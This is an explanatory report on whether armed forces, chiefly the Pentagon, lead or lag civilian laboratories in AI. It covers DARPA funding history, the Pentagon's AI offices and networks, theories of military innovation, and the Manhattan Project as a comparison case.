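# Military adoption of AI: do defence establishments lead or lag civilian labs?

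## What it means for a military to lead or lag in AI

Military adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) is the acquisition and use of AI by armed forces and the ministries and agencies around them. In the United States, the military funded much of the early AI research. Private companies now build the most capable systems, mostly for civilian customers, and armed forces buy or license them. People disagree about whether defence establishments are ahead of those companies or behind them, partly because they mean different things by "ahead" and partly because of secrecy.

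A country's defence establishment consists of its armed forces, defence ministry, military research agencies and signals-intelligence agencies (which intercept communications). Arms manufacturers are not part of it, even when a defence ministry is their only customer.

### Frontier AI and who makes it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whoever made them. Harris and Cho (2026), in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe such models as the most advanced "foundation models", which developers train on large datasets and customers can use for many tasks. The date matters because a ministry that takes two years to install a frontier model will end up with one that is no longer at the frontier.

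In November 2026 the frontier moved several times within ten days. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the group's standard for an employee.

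No army or ministry appears among these makers, and a wider count looks much the same. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists for 2025, companies built 87, companies and universities together built five, academia alone built one, and two are classed as "other". Researchers at Epoch AI choose the models by hand for state-of-the-art results, historical importance or heavy citation, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not complete. The count is good evidence about who leads in public, but a model known only to people with security clearances could hardly get onto the list, so the count is weak evidence about what a secret laboratory may have.

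The models on TecAdmin's list are also closed, meaning that the company keeps the trained parameters (the "weights") private and customers send in requests. An army needs the maker's cooperation to use a closed model, but it can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, on its own machines without the maker's permission.

### Four ways to be ahead

A military can lead or lag in at least four separate senses:

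1. Lead in invention: being first to build a given AI capability.
2. Lead in access: being able to use a given model before others can, on the networks where the work is done.
3. Lead in adoption: having more of one's people and routine work actually using AI.
4. Lead in fielding: having AI at work in military operations, including uses with no civilian counterpart.

The Pentagon trails civilian laboratories in inventing AI, since as far as outsiders can tell it has built none of the frontier models. Yet it runs the Maven Smart System, which is an AI-powered platform for intelligence and targeting, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. The Pentagon is therefore ahead of every civilian laboratory in fielding AI for military use, though partly because civilian organisations have no targets to strike and the laboratories are not competing with it. Comparing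 one army with another is usually a more informative way to judge fielding.

A military can lead or lag in its access to models. The public can use many frontier models on the day of release, but developers restrict some to approved customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations that it has verified. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A defence agency could get such a model before the public does. It can also lose access to models that remain publicly available. Harris and Cho recount how the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems in 2026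 after a dispute over permitted uses.

The usual evidence of adoption is a count of users. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents on GenAI.mil, the portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models. Few employers could match that many users. But the count is a better measure of reach than of work done, because someone who logged in once may count the same as someone who drafts every report with a model.

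### From military money to company money

AI research began outside the defence agencies. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the field to Claude Shannon's papers on computer chess, written at Bell Laboratories in 1950, and to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, for which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 while companies paid their own researchers. Military funding soon followed. Through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had set up, the Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. IBM's early enthusiasm for AI faded, and an internal company report from around 1960 strongly opposed broad support for it.

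The scale of military support changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's research agency, now the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), opened a computing office. The National Research Council found that DARPA provided most US support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. One DARPA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the office, justified the money by arguing that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. But for the first 10 to 15 years, researchers could regard their work as more or less free of immediate applications. DARPA later turned towards applied research tied to military needs.

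Some of the results reached civilians on a large scale. DARPA's Grand Challenges in the 2000s led to the first self-driving cars, and its personal assistant project produced Apple's Siri, according to *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020), a sympathetic account of the agency. In both cases the military paid for the invention and consumer companies did much of the adopting.

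By then the balance had been shifting for some time. The Defense Innovation Board was a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, which has since merged it with the Defense Science Board (Defense One, 2026). In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, published in October 2019, the board wrote that much innovation in computing, including AI, had taken place in the private sector since the early 1980s. It added that, for the first time in recent history, neither the Pentagon nor its traditional contractors "controls or maintains favorable access to the advances of computing and AI". *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a serving military lawyer, repeats the remark but omits the word "recent", which is worth keeping given where the field began.

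The dates do not match exactly, and no single year marks the changeover. DARPA was still the main supporter of AI research in the 1990s, a decade after companies had supposedly taken over much of the innovation. The most likely explanation is that the National Research Council was looking mainly at who paid for research and the Board at who produced new computing technology, and that funding changed more slowly.

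In his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, former Google head Schmidt (2018) concluded from the shift that everyone in the world, including US competitors, had equal access to the technology, and that the Pentagon's slow process for writing requirements did more to hinder adoption than to help it. The claim of equal access now looks dated. Companies vet the buyers of some models, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models for 18 days, during which Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

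Schmidt's complaint about adoption was more widely shared. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, told the Defense Innovation Board that the Pentagon had struggled to field useful AI, partly because companies developed AI for consumers and partly because military data were dirty. Bowne wrote that the Pentagon lagged far behind the commercial sector in integrating AI into its operations. Both judgements predate GenAI.mil and may no longer hold in 2026.

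### The Pentagon and its AI office

In September 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing the Department of Defense to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, but only Congress can change the legal name. In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 for a defence bill that would do so (Freking, 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). The Pentagon's spokesman was still pressing Congress to act in late October (Defence24, 2026, *Trouble at the US Department of War. Are Trump’s plans falling apart?*), and legislators were negotiating the final bill at the end of November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*). This report uses "the Pentagon" for the department under either name.

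Its central AI office has changed more often. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the office back to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to bring AI into operational use. In December 2021 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the centre replaced with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO down a level, under its research and engineering chief. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the 2018 centre, thought the message to the force was that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters expected the move to bring research and deployment closer together.

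The Pentagon renamed its CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, and the office keeps the same programmes. Technologists normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence overall, so the office's new name is no evidence that the Pentagon has one. Anyone searching federal documents from late 2026 onwards has to try both terms.

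Two smaller offices matter for buying and testing. The Defense Innovation Unit looks for commercial technology and contracts for it quickly, and the Strategic Capabilities Office builds prototypes of new systems and tries unconventional uses of existing ones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* reports that a January 2026 memo grouped both with DARPA and the CDAO under a single chief technology officer.

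### Classified networks, prototypes and fielded systems

Governments keep classified material on networks separate from the public internet, so an analyst cannot use a model on secret files until someone installs it on a network cleared to hold them. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Impact Levels 6 and 7 are the classified environments. A military's lead or lag in access depends heavily on how long a model takes to reach those levels. Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified US government networks. Harris and Cho report that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies on its classified systems.

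A military that has installed a model has not necessarily fielded a system. A prototype tests whether something works, while a fielded system is in regular use by the units it was meant for, with the necessary training and maintenance. The Pentagon often pays for prototypes through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and can lead to production. Many projects never reach production. GovCIO's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends Culture, Strategic Capital Improvements* explains what officials call the "valley of death", in which projects stall or fail once the initial funding runs out.

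A report that an army has used autonomous weapons is not, on its own, evidence that it leads in AI. Under Pentagon policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and fairly simple electronics can do this. The United States developed two unmanned aircraft for attacking radars, Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, but cancelled them in 1984 and 1989, before either was fully deployed. Israel deployed a comparable weapon, the Harpy. The Defense Innovation Board discusses all three and classes the two American aircraft as autonomous weapons without AI.

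Cameron Stanley, who heads the renamed CDAO, said in November 2026 that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes". That may be true of the Maven Smart System but not of a dozen other projects. Checking the claim requires evidence about each system.

### What outsiders can see

The evidence includes theory and history; figures on money, staff and chips; contract records; audits and trials; the dates models reached military users; reports from wars; court filings; and procurement records from other countries. Secrecy weakens some of these sources more than others. Audits and court filings are fairly reliable because auditors can ask for internal papers and courts can punish false statements, but they cover only programmes that somebody chose to audit or sue over. Reports from wars are much less reliable because officials decide what to release and have reasons both to boast and to conceal.

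Public contract records have large gaps. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, but Harris and Cho found that the only contract with the company on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database, was an $18,960 award from the State Department. On the commercial side, Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Even a fully declassified military model would therefore be hard to compare with them.

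## Theories of why armed forces adopt new technology early or late

Scholars studied how armies and navies adopt new technology long before AI was available to them. Their theories mostly cover adoption and fielding, and explain little about who invents the technology. Each theory implies something an outsider could look for, which is useful because the most direct evidence on military AI is secret.

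### What an innovation costs and what it disrupts

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that to adopt a new military technology, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Horowitz later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, from 2022 to 2024.

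The cost of adopting an innovation depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational difficulty depends on how far the innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task, or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits should therefore favour rich, established forces, while cheap ones that upset those habits should favour newer or more flexible organisations, even poor ones.

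The aircraft carrier shows why organisational factors matter in adoption. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, recounts that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918. The navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The Japanese and US navies moved ahead of it by using carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare.

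Flexibility is hard to measure, though. When Horowitz applied the theory to terrorist groups, he used a group's age to gauge how readily it could adopt suicide bombing. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected, in an exchange published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo | ISSF, that age did not fit the management research behind the theory and that size would be a better measure. An analyst who chooses the measure after seeing the result can make the theory fit almost anything, so a fair test on the Pentagon would require choosing the measure beforehand.

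In 2018 Horowitz described AI as an "enabler", closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. Software that tags holiday photographs does much the same job as the software in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video. Horowitz reasoned that if military uses stay that close to civilian ones, AI should spread quickly between armed forces and first movers will gain little. If the most important uses come out of military research, or if only the richest countries and companies can afford the computing power, early adopters should keep their lead for longer.

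Events since then have partly supported each view. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, yet Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, puts open-weight models just three months behind the best. Dotterrer concludes that nobody can keep the ideas to themselves, so the advantage will go to whichever country fields them fastest. That could be China, even though American laboratories build better models, because its policy of military-civil fusion draws civilian firms and universities into military work. But Dotterrer infers China's speed from the structure of its institutions and does not measure how long its army takes to field new technology.

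Adoption-capacity theory also predicts that a single force will adopt some kinds of AI faster than others. Image recognition helps units do what they already do, and wealthy militaries can afford it. Swarms of cheap drones might make large ships and aircraft look obsolete, and Horowitz notes that it is hard for a force that believes it is already ahead to justify such a change. The theory therefore implies that the United States will be quick to adopt AI that analyses video and slow to adopt AI that threatens to displace its main weapons.

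Horowitz still holds most of these views. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he said that AI could be in every military system within a decade, and that the open question was where and for what purpose. A chatbot trained on internet data will not help detect a Russian missile launch sooner, because that takes specialised data. A country can therefore have the best commercial models and still lack the AI it needs for a particular military task.

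Horowitz also suggested that fear can matter as much as capacity. A nuclear power that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has more reason to hand decisions to machines than the United States, which has made clear that it wants no AI deep inside nuclear command. His example was North Korea, though he said he had no idea what its leaders think. A country that lags in nearly everything else might therefore be the first to field AI in nuclear command.

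### Electricity as the precedent

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, also compare AI with electricity, but they disagree with Horowitz's first scenario, in which commercial technology narrows the gap between armed forces. They begin with the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and delivers its full benefits only when other things change around it. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

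Ding and Dafoe call the military version of this process a "general-purpose military transformation". It happens through many separate applications, most of them not weapons, and partly through more productive domestic industry. Its largest effects take decades to appear. Under their "industrial dependency hypothesis", the militaries with the most to gain are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology, because most of the skill and investment is there.

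Their test case is Britain and Russia around the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It sponsored research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. Japan sent a delegation to study its electric mines in 1877, and the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts, and the war cut off the imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg, where the Germans took 100,000 prisoners, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, became very good at intercepting and jamming other countries' signals.

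Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been more conservative. To check whether these differences explained the gap in electrification, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which had almost no civilian uses and so depended less on a broad industry. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. This suggests that poverty and conservatism do not explain all of the gap. The comparison is loose because it sets the number and quality of submarines against how well an entire signals system worked, and Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case can support only limited conclusions.

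In Ding and Dafoe's view, a military that acquires one dynamo has not adopted electricity. By the same reasoning, an army that downloads an open-weight model has access to AI but has not yet adopted it. It still needs engineers who can fit the model to hundreds of different jobs, and Ding and Dafoe think a wide supply of such people matters more than a few star researchers. The US Navy was short of sailors with electrical skills in the 1890s. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor, complained that most sailors who became proficient left for civilian life.

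Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and calculate that, at electricity's pace, the period before its main military effects could last until around the 2050s. This estimate is the weakest part of their argument because it assumes AI will follow the pace of a different technology, and they acknowledge evidence that newer general-purpose technologies take effect sooner. The estimate is compatible with Horowitz's expectation that every military system will contain AI within a decade, since a system can contain AI for years before anyone reorganises to make good use of it.

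### Whether the push comes from civilians or from officers

A country may have the money and industry to adopt a new military technology and still not adopt it until somebody forces the change. Political scientists have long argued over who forces it.

Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces seldom innovate on their own, because large organisations prefer predictable routines and guard their independence. They change when civilian leaders, alarmed by a defeat or a growing threat, intervene, often with help from a maverick officer who supplies the expertise. Posen's best-known example is British air defence in the late 1930s, when ministers pushed the Royal Air Force towards fighters while its leaders preferred bombers.

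Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991), arguing that civilians rarely have the knowledge to redesign how a force fights and that mavericks lack the standing to make colleagues follow them. In his account, peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win and then create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise it. This can take a generation, because those officers have to rise to command. Rosen also read the British case differently, crediting air force officers who had worked on air defence well before the ministers intervened.

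The history of naval radio fits Posen's theory better. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899, but Ding and Dafoe report that it took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Captains had been masters of their ships, and radio let officials on land give them orders. It took several acts of Congress, orders from President Wilson and a world war to complete the change. Fiske, who had more than 130 inventions, had pressed the navy from within to take electricity seriously. In 1890 he proposed a corps of military electricians, but it took eight years and a war with Spain before a vice-president of General Electric formed one.

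The Pentagon has put clear pressure on its staff to adopt AI, directing them to integrate commercial models within thirty days of public release. Rosen's theory emphasises promotions instead, and the evidence there is mixed. The US Army trains experienced officers in machine learning alongside Carnegie Mellon University, and in December 2025 it created a formal career track for AI specialists. But Dotterrer reports that officers in the Army's AI Scholars programme do worse at promotion than the force at large, although the programme attracts some of the Army's strongest academic candidates. The programme takes four years, and by the time officers return they have missed most of their chance to hold the posts that lead to promotion. Dotterrer has a stake in the matter as a member of the programme's first cohort, and takes the finding from another officer's article. If the finding is right,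 Rosen's theory would predict that the Army will buy plenty of AI but change little about how it fights.

### "Normal" and "abnormal" technology

A more recent dispute is about whether armed forces behave like other large organisations. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three processes, each with its own limit on speed: inventing new methods, turning those methods into products, and diffusion, meaning the spread of actual use through society.

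Technology spreads more slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that is available only once somebody suspects sepsis. Technology also spreads slowly because people take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

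Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics", and say only that it needs a deeper analysis than they give it. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, goes too far in reading this as agreement that the military is an exception, in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, written for the website Lawfare. But Sullivan also has independent reasons for thinking that armed forces will move faster.

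Armed forces may adopt new technology earlier than companies because commanders have to assume the worst about what an enemy is building, while companies hesitate to replace something that works. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy tells staff that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and orders a review of resources for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. When a project fails, taxpayers, soldiers or civilians bear the consequences. Ukraine, for instance, invites foreign arms companies to test their products at the front. Outsiders also have trouble finding the failures. A judge will notice if a chatbot invents a legal citation, but classification and state-secrets rules keep most military errors out of court.

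Liability, regulators and public embarrassment are among the main things that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals, but Sullivan argues that they are weak or absent in armed forces. Someone could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about medicine and still predict rapid military adoption. Sullivan's argument is a good answer to anyone who simply extends the "normal technology" view to armies.

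Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply to Sullivan predates Sullivan's writing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that access to a tool does not show how much people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In a survey, a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Like the GenAI.mil user count, Sullivan's statement that the Pentagon has deployed frontier AI to "millions of personnel" does not show how much they use it. Records of hours and tasks would be better evidence.

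Some of Sullivan's reasons for early adoption could also explain delay. An institution that is not penalised for its failures can start projects quickly, but it also loses little by never finishing them, and Sullivan acknowledges that many costly weapons never reach the battlefield. Microsoft's failed headset for the US Army, for example, recently stalled between purchase and use. Secrecy hides slow progress as well as errors. Sullivan concedes that no outsider knows how well Israel's targeting tools performed in Gaza, even though they raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day.

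Rivalry and secrecy do not obviously shorten the time it takes to retrain a staff and rebuild its routines. The US Navy had rivals throughout the 15 years it resisted radio, and it completed the change only after a war. Two of Sullivan's best examples, Israel and Ukraine, were also at war. The argument that armed forces adopt technology quickly therefore looks stronger for armies at war than for a ministry in peacetime.

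Rapid progress in AI models does not settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough should not count against their view, which is about how fast people put AI to use. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

### Predictions that evidence could test

The row on normal technology extends that view to armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor have not done themselves.

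| Theory | Expected leader | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption-capacity theory (Horowitz) | Forces that can both afford a given use of AI and reorganise around it | A large, long-established force quickly adopts AI that displaces its main weapons or its elite officers |
| General-purpose military transformation (Ding and Dafoe) | Militaries with a broad AI industry at home, after long delays | A military with little AI industry at home uses AI widely and well, or the largest effects arrive within a few years |
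| Civilian intervention (Posen) | Forces whose political leaders feel threatened and push for change | Broad adoption begins before ministers or legislators press for it |
| Innovation by officers (Rosen) | Forces that promote their AI specialists | Units change how they fight while AI specialists keep missing promotion |
| AI as normal technology, extended to armies | Civilian users in low-risk work, with armed forces slow wherever errors are costly | Records of hours and tasks show AI quickly taking over high-stakes military work |
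| Military AI as abnormal technology (Sullivan) | Armed forces, ahead of most civilian institutions | Armed forces with strong rivals take years to get from purchase to regular use |

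## The atomic bomb, from civilian scientists to the army

Theories of adoption mostly concern armed forces taking up technology that others have already built. People who expect governments to take frontier AI away from companies usually cite a different kind of case, the atomic bomb, which university scientists started and the US Army finished. Its history is mainly relevant to who leads in invention. Civilians led for about three and a half years after the discovery that made the bomb possible. Then the army took charge, and spending rose more than a hundredfold.

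### The discovery and the first approaches to government

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled the Nazis to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission. Each split also released neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Such a reaction could supply power if it was controlled, or make a bomb if it was not. The physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's official history.

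The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, applied for a patent the next year, and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) found that the patent had very few strategic consequences and played no part in Britain's later interest in the bomb.

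The US Navy heard about fission early too. In March 1939 George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its representatives to meet fellow physicist Enrico Fermi. The Navy's representatives expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep them informed, but nothing more came of the meeting. The physicist Henry Smyth described the episode in the US government's first public account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, published in 1945 and available from Atomic Archive.

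The Navy's caution was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1939. Fermi himself thought a bomb was unlikely. That May, the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of material, or 13 tons with a reflector around it, either of which would have been too heavy for any aircraft of the time.

The pressure on Washington came from a small group of immigrants. Smyth thought this was because American-born physicists were too unused to military work to know what to do. In July 1939 Szilard and another Hungarian, Eugene Wigner, visited Albert Einstein. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might yield extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed to be working on them. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of the president, took the letter to the White House on 11 October.

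Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, with one army officer, one navy officer and a civilian chairman, Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards. It first met on 21 October 1939, and soon asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. In February 1940 the Army and Navy transferred $6,000 to buy materials. This was the first government money, but private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940.

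### Britain works out that a bomb is practical

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a different weight) that a uranium bomb needs. American scientists had been thinking about slow neutrons, which split uranium-235 most readily. But in a slow-neutron bomb, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted.

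In February 1940 Frisch, by then in Britain, and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, calculated what fast neutrons would do in nearly pure uranium-235. They concluded that a bomb might need only a pound or two of it. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee of scientists, codenamed MAUD, to study the question.

The MAUD Committee reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The committee estimated that a plant producing ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but according to Ord, the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. It is hard to know whether Washington would have gone ahead in 1941 had it known the true cost.

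Historians disagree about how the British findings reached the Americans who could act on them. In Ord's account, Briggs filed the report away without showing it to the American scientists, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, had to fly over to tell them. Gosling gives more credit to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research, and James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard. They saw a draft in July and began to strengthen the American programme. But Ord lists Bush among those who had held it back.

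Both descriptions of Bush fit the dates. In May and July 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences told Bush that the research was worth continuing, but did not say it would produce anything useful in the coming war. Bush acted only after a group of respected scientists had given a specific design and a date.

### Civilian committees, then the army

Research on the bomb passed from universities to a civilian government body before it reached the army. In June 1940 Bush persuaded Roosevelt, in a meeting of under ten minutes, to create the National Defense Research Committee, through which civilian scientists would direct research for the war. Bush took over the Uranium Committee and removed its military members. Gosling explains that the new body, unlike the old one, did not depend on the armed services for money, though Smyth records that the Army and Navy still supplied the initial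 funds for its uranium contracts.

A year later Roosevelt put Bush in charge of a larger civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which reported directly to the president. Uranium was still a small part of its work. By November 1941 the office had approved 16 uranium projects worth a total of about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

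On 9 October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt about the British findings. Roosevelt wanted faster research and let Bush discuss construction with the Army, but ruled out production without further approval. In November, a month before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, a third Academy review supported the British conclusion and put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50 million to $100 million.

By May 1942 the scientists had four possible ways of making bomb material and could not tell which was best. On 23 May their leaders recommended taking all four to the pilot-plant stage and planning for full production. This meant building factories, and in June the Army began to take over. It gave the job to Colonel James Marshall of the Army Corps of Engineers, and on 13 August it established the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name. On 17 September it put Colonel Leslie Groves,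 an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command of the whole effort.

Civilians had therefore led for about 42 months from the discovery of fission to June 1942, or 45 months if measured to Groves's appointment. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima 80 months after the discovery, so civilians led for slightly more than half of that period.

They did so with less than 1% of the money. Ord puts spending between the first Uranium Committee and late 1942 at $15 million, out of $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945. Gosling gives a wartime total of about $2.2 billion. The figures in the table show the growth in scale, but they can't be added together because they mix approvals, budgets and actual spending.

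| Date | Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | Materials, from the Army and Navy |
| November 1940 | $40,000 | First contract under Bush's committee, with Columbia University |
| November 1941 | About $300,000 | All 16 uranium projects approved so far |
| December 1941 | $400,000 | One method of separating uranium, at Berkeley |
| Mid-1942 | $54 million for the Army, about $30 million for Bush's agency | Proposed budget for 1943 |
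| December 1942 | $500 million | Full-scale plants, approved by Roosevelt |
| August 1945 | $1.83 billion | Total spent since 1939 |

The workforce also grew, and by June 1944 the project's contractors employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans. Because turnover was high, about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. Nobody kept a careful count of the scientists, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a historical organisation, estimates that there were 6,000 to 10,000.

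### Why the army took over

The project moved to the army mainly because of the size of the factories it needed. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by a weight difference of less than 2%. A single magnetic separator using 1940 equipment would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. Separation eventually accounted for about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and scientific work for only 8%. No university could build plants on that scale, but the Army Corps of Engineers routinely managed large construction projects.

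Gosling also cites the need for security, though civilian scientists were already keeping secrets. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish graphite measurements that would have been useful to Germany, and in 1940 American physicists set up a voluntary system for holding back papers. Bush blocked further publication on uranium that summer. These arrangements worked for a few hundred people who knew one another but could hardly have worked for factories with tens of thousands of employees, so part of the case for military security also came from the project's scale.

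Materials were scarce in wartime, and the project needed a high official priority rating to get them. The army did not secure one immediately. Marshall was cautious, failed to get a higher rating, and delayed buying a good site in Tennessee while the scientists pressed for it. Groves got both the site and a better rating within two days. Who ran the project seems to have mattered as much as which institution owned it.

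The scientists had been asking the government to do more for three years, and it was Bush, not the army, who arranged the transfer. This fits Posen's theory, in which civilians push armed forces to change, better than Rosen's, in which senior officers lead the change. But both theories are about how armed forces fight, and the bomb project changed little about that before August 1945.

The army still depended on civilians after taking over, and they did most of the inventing. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, universities continued their research, and Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium works. DuPont's managers thought success by 1945 was unlikely and were reluctant to take the job. On 1 December 1942 Groves told the company to start design and construction. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining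 chain reaction the next day, so the army had taken control before anyone had shown that the basic process worked.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

The original ideas behind both the atomic bomb and AI came from outside the armed forces. Funding for work on fission then shifted from foundation grants to an army budget in less than four years, while funding for AI shifted from the military to companies over decades.

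AI companies can pay for their own work, which removes the main reason for the wartime handover to the army. Spending on the bomb peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of US national income, and only a government would have spent so much on something that might not work. In 2026, companies pay for frontier models and the data centres used to train them. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), describes how they first drew on their own large cash reserves and then turned to Wall Street. A government could still join in or take over, but the companies do not need an army to build their data centres.

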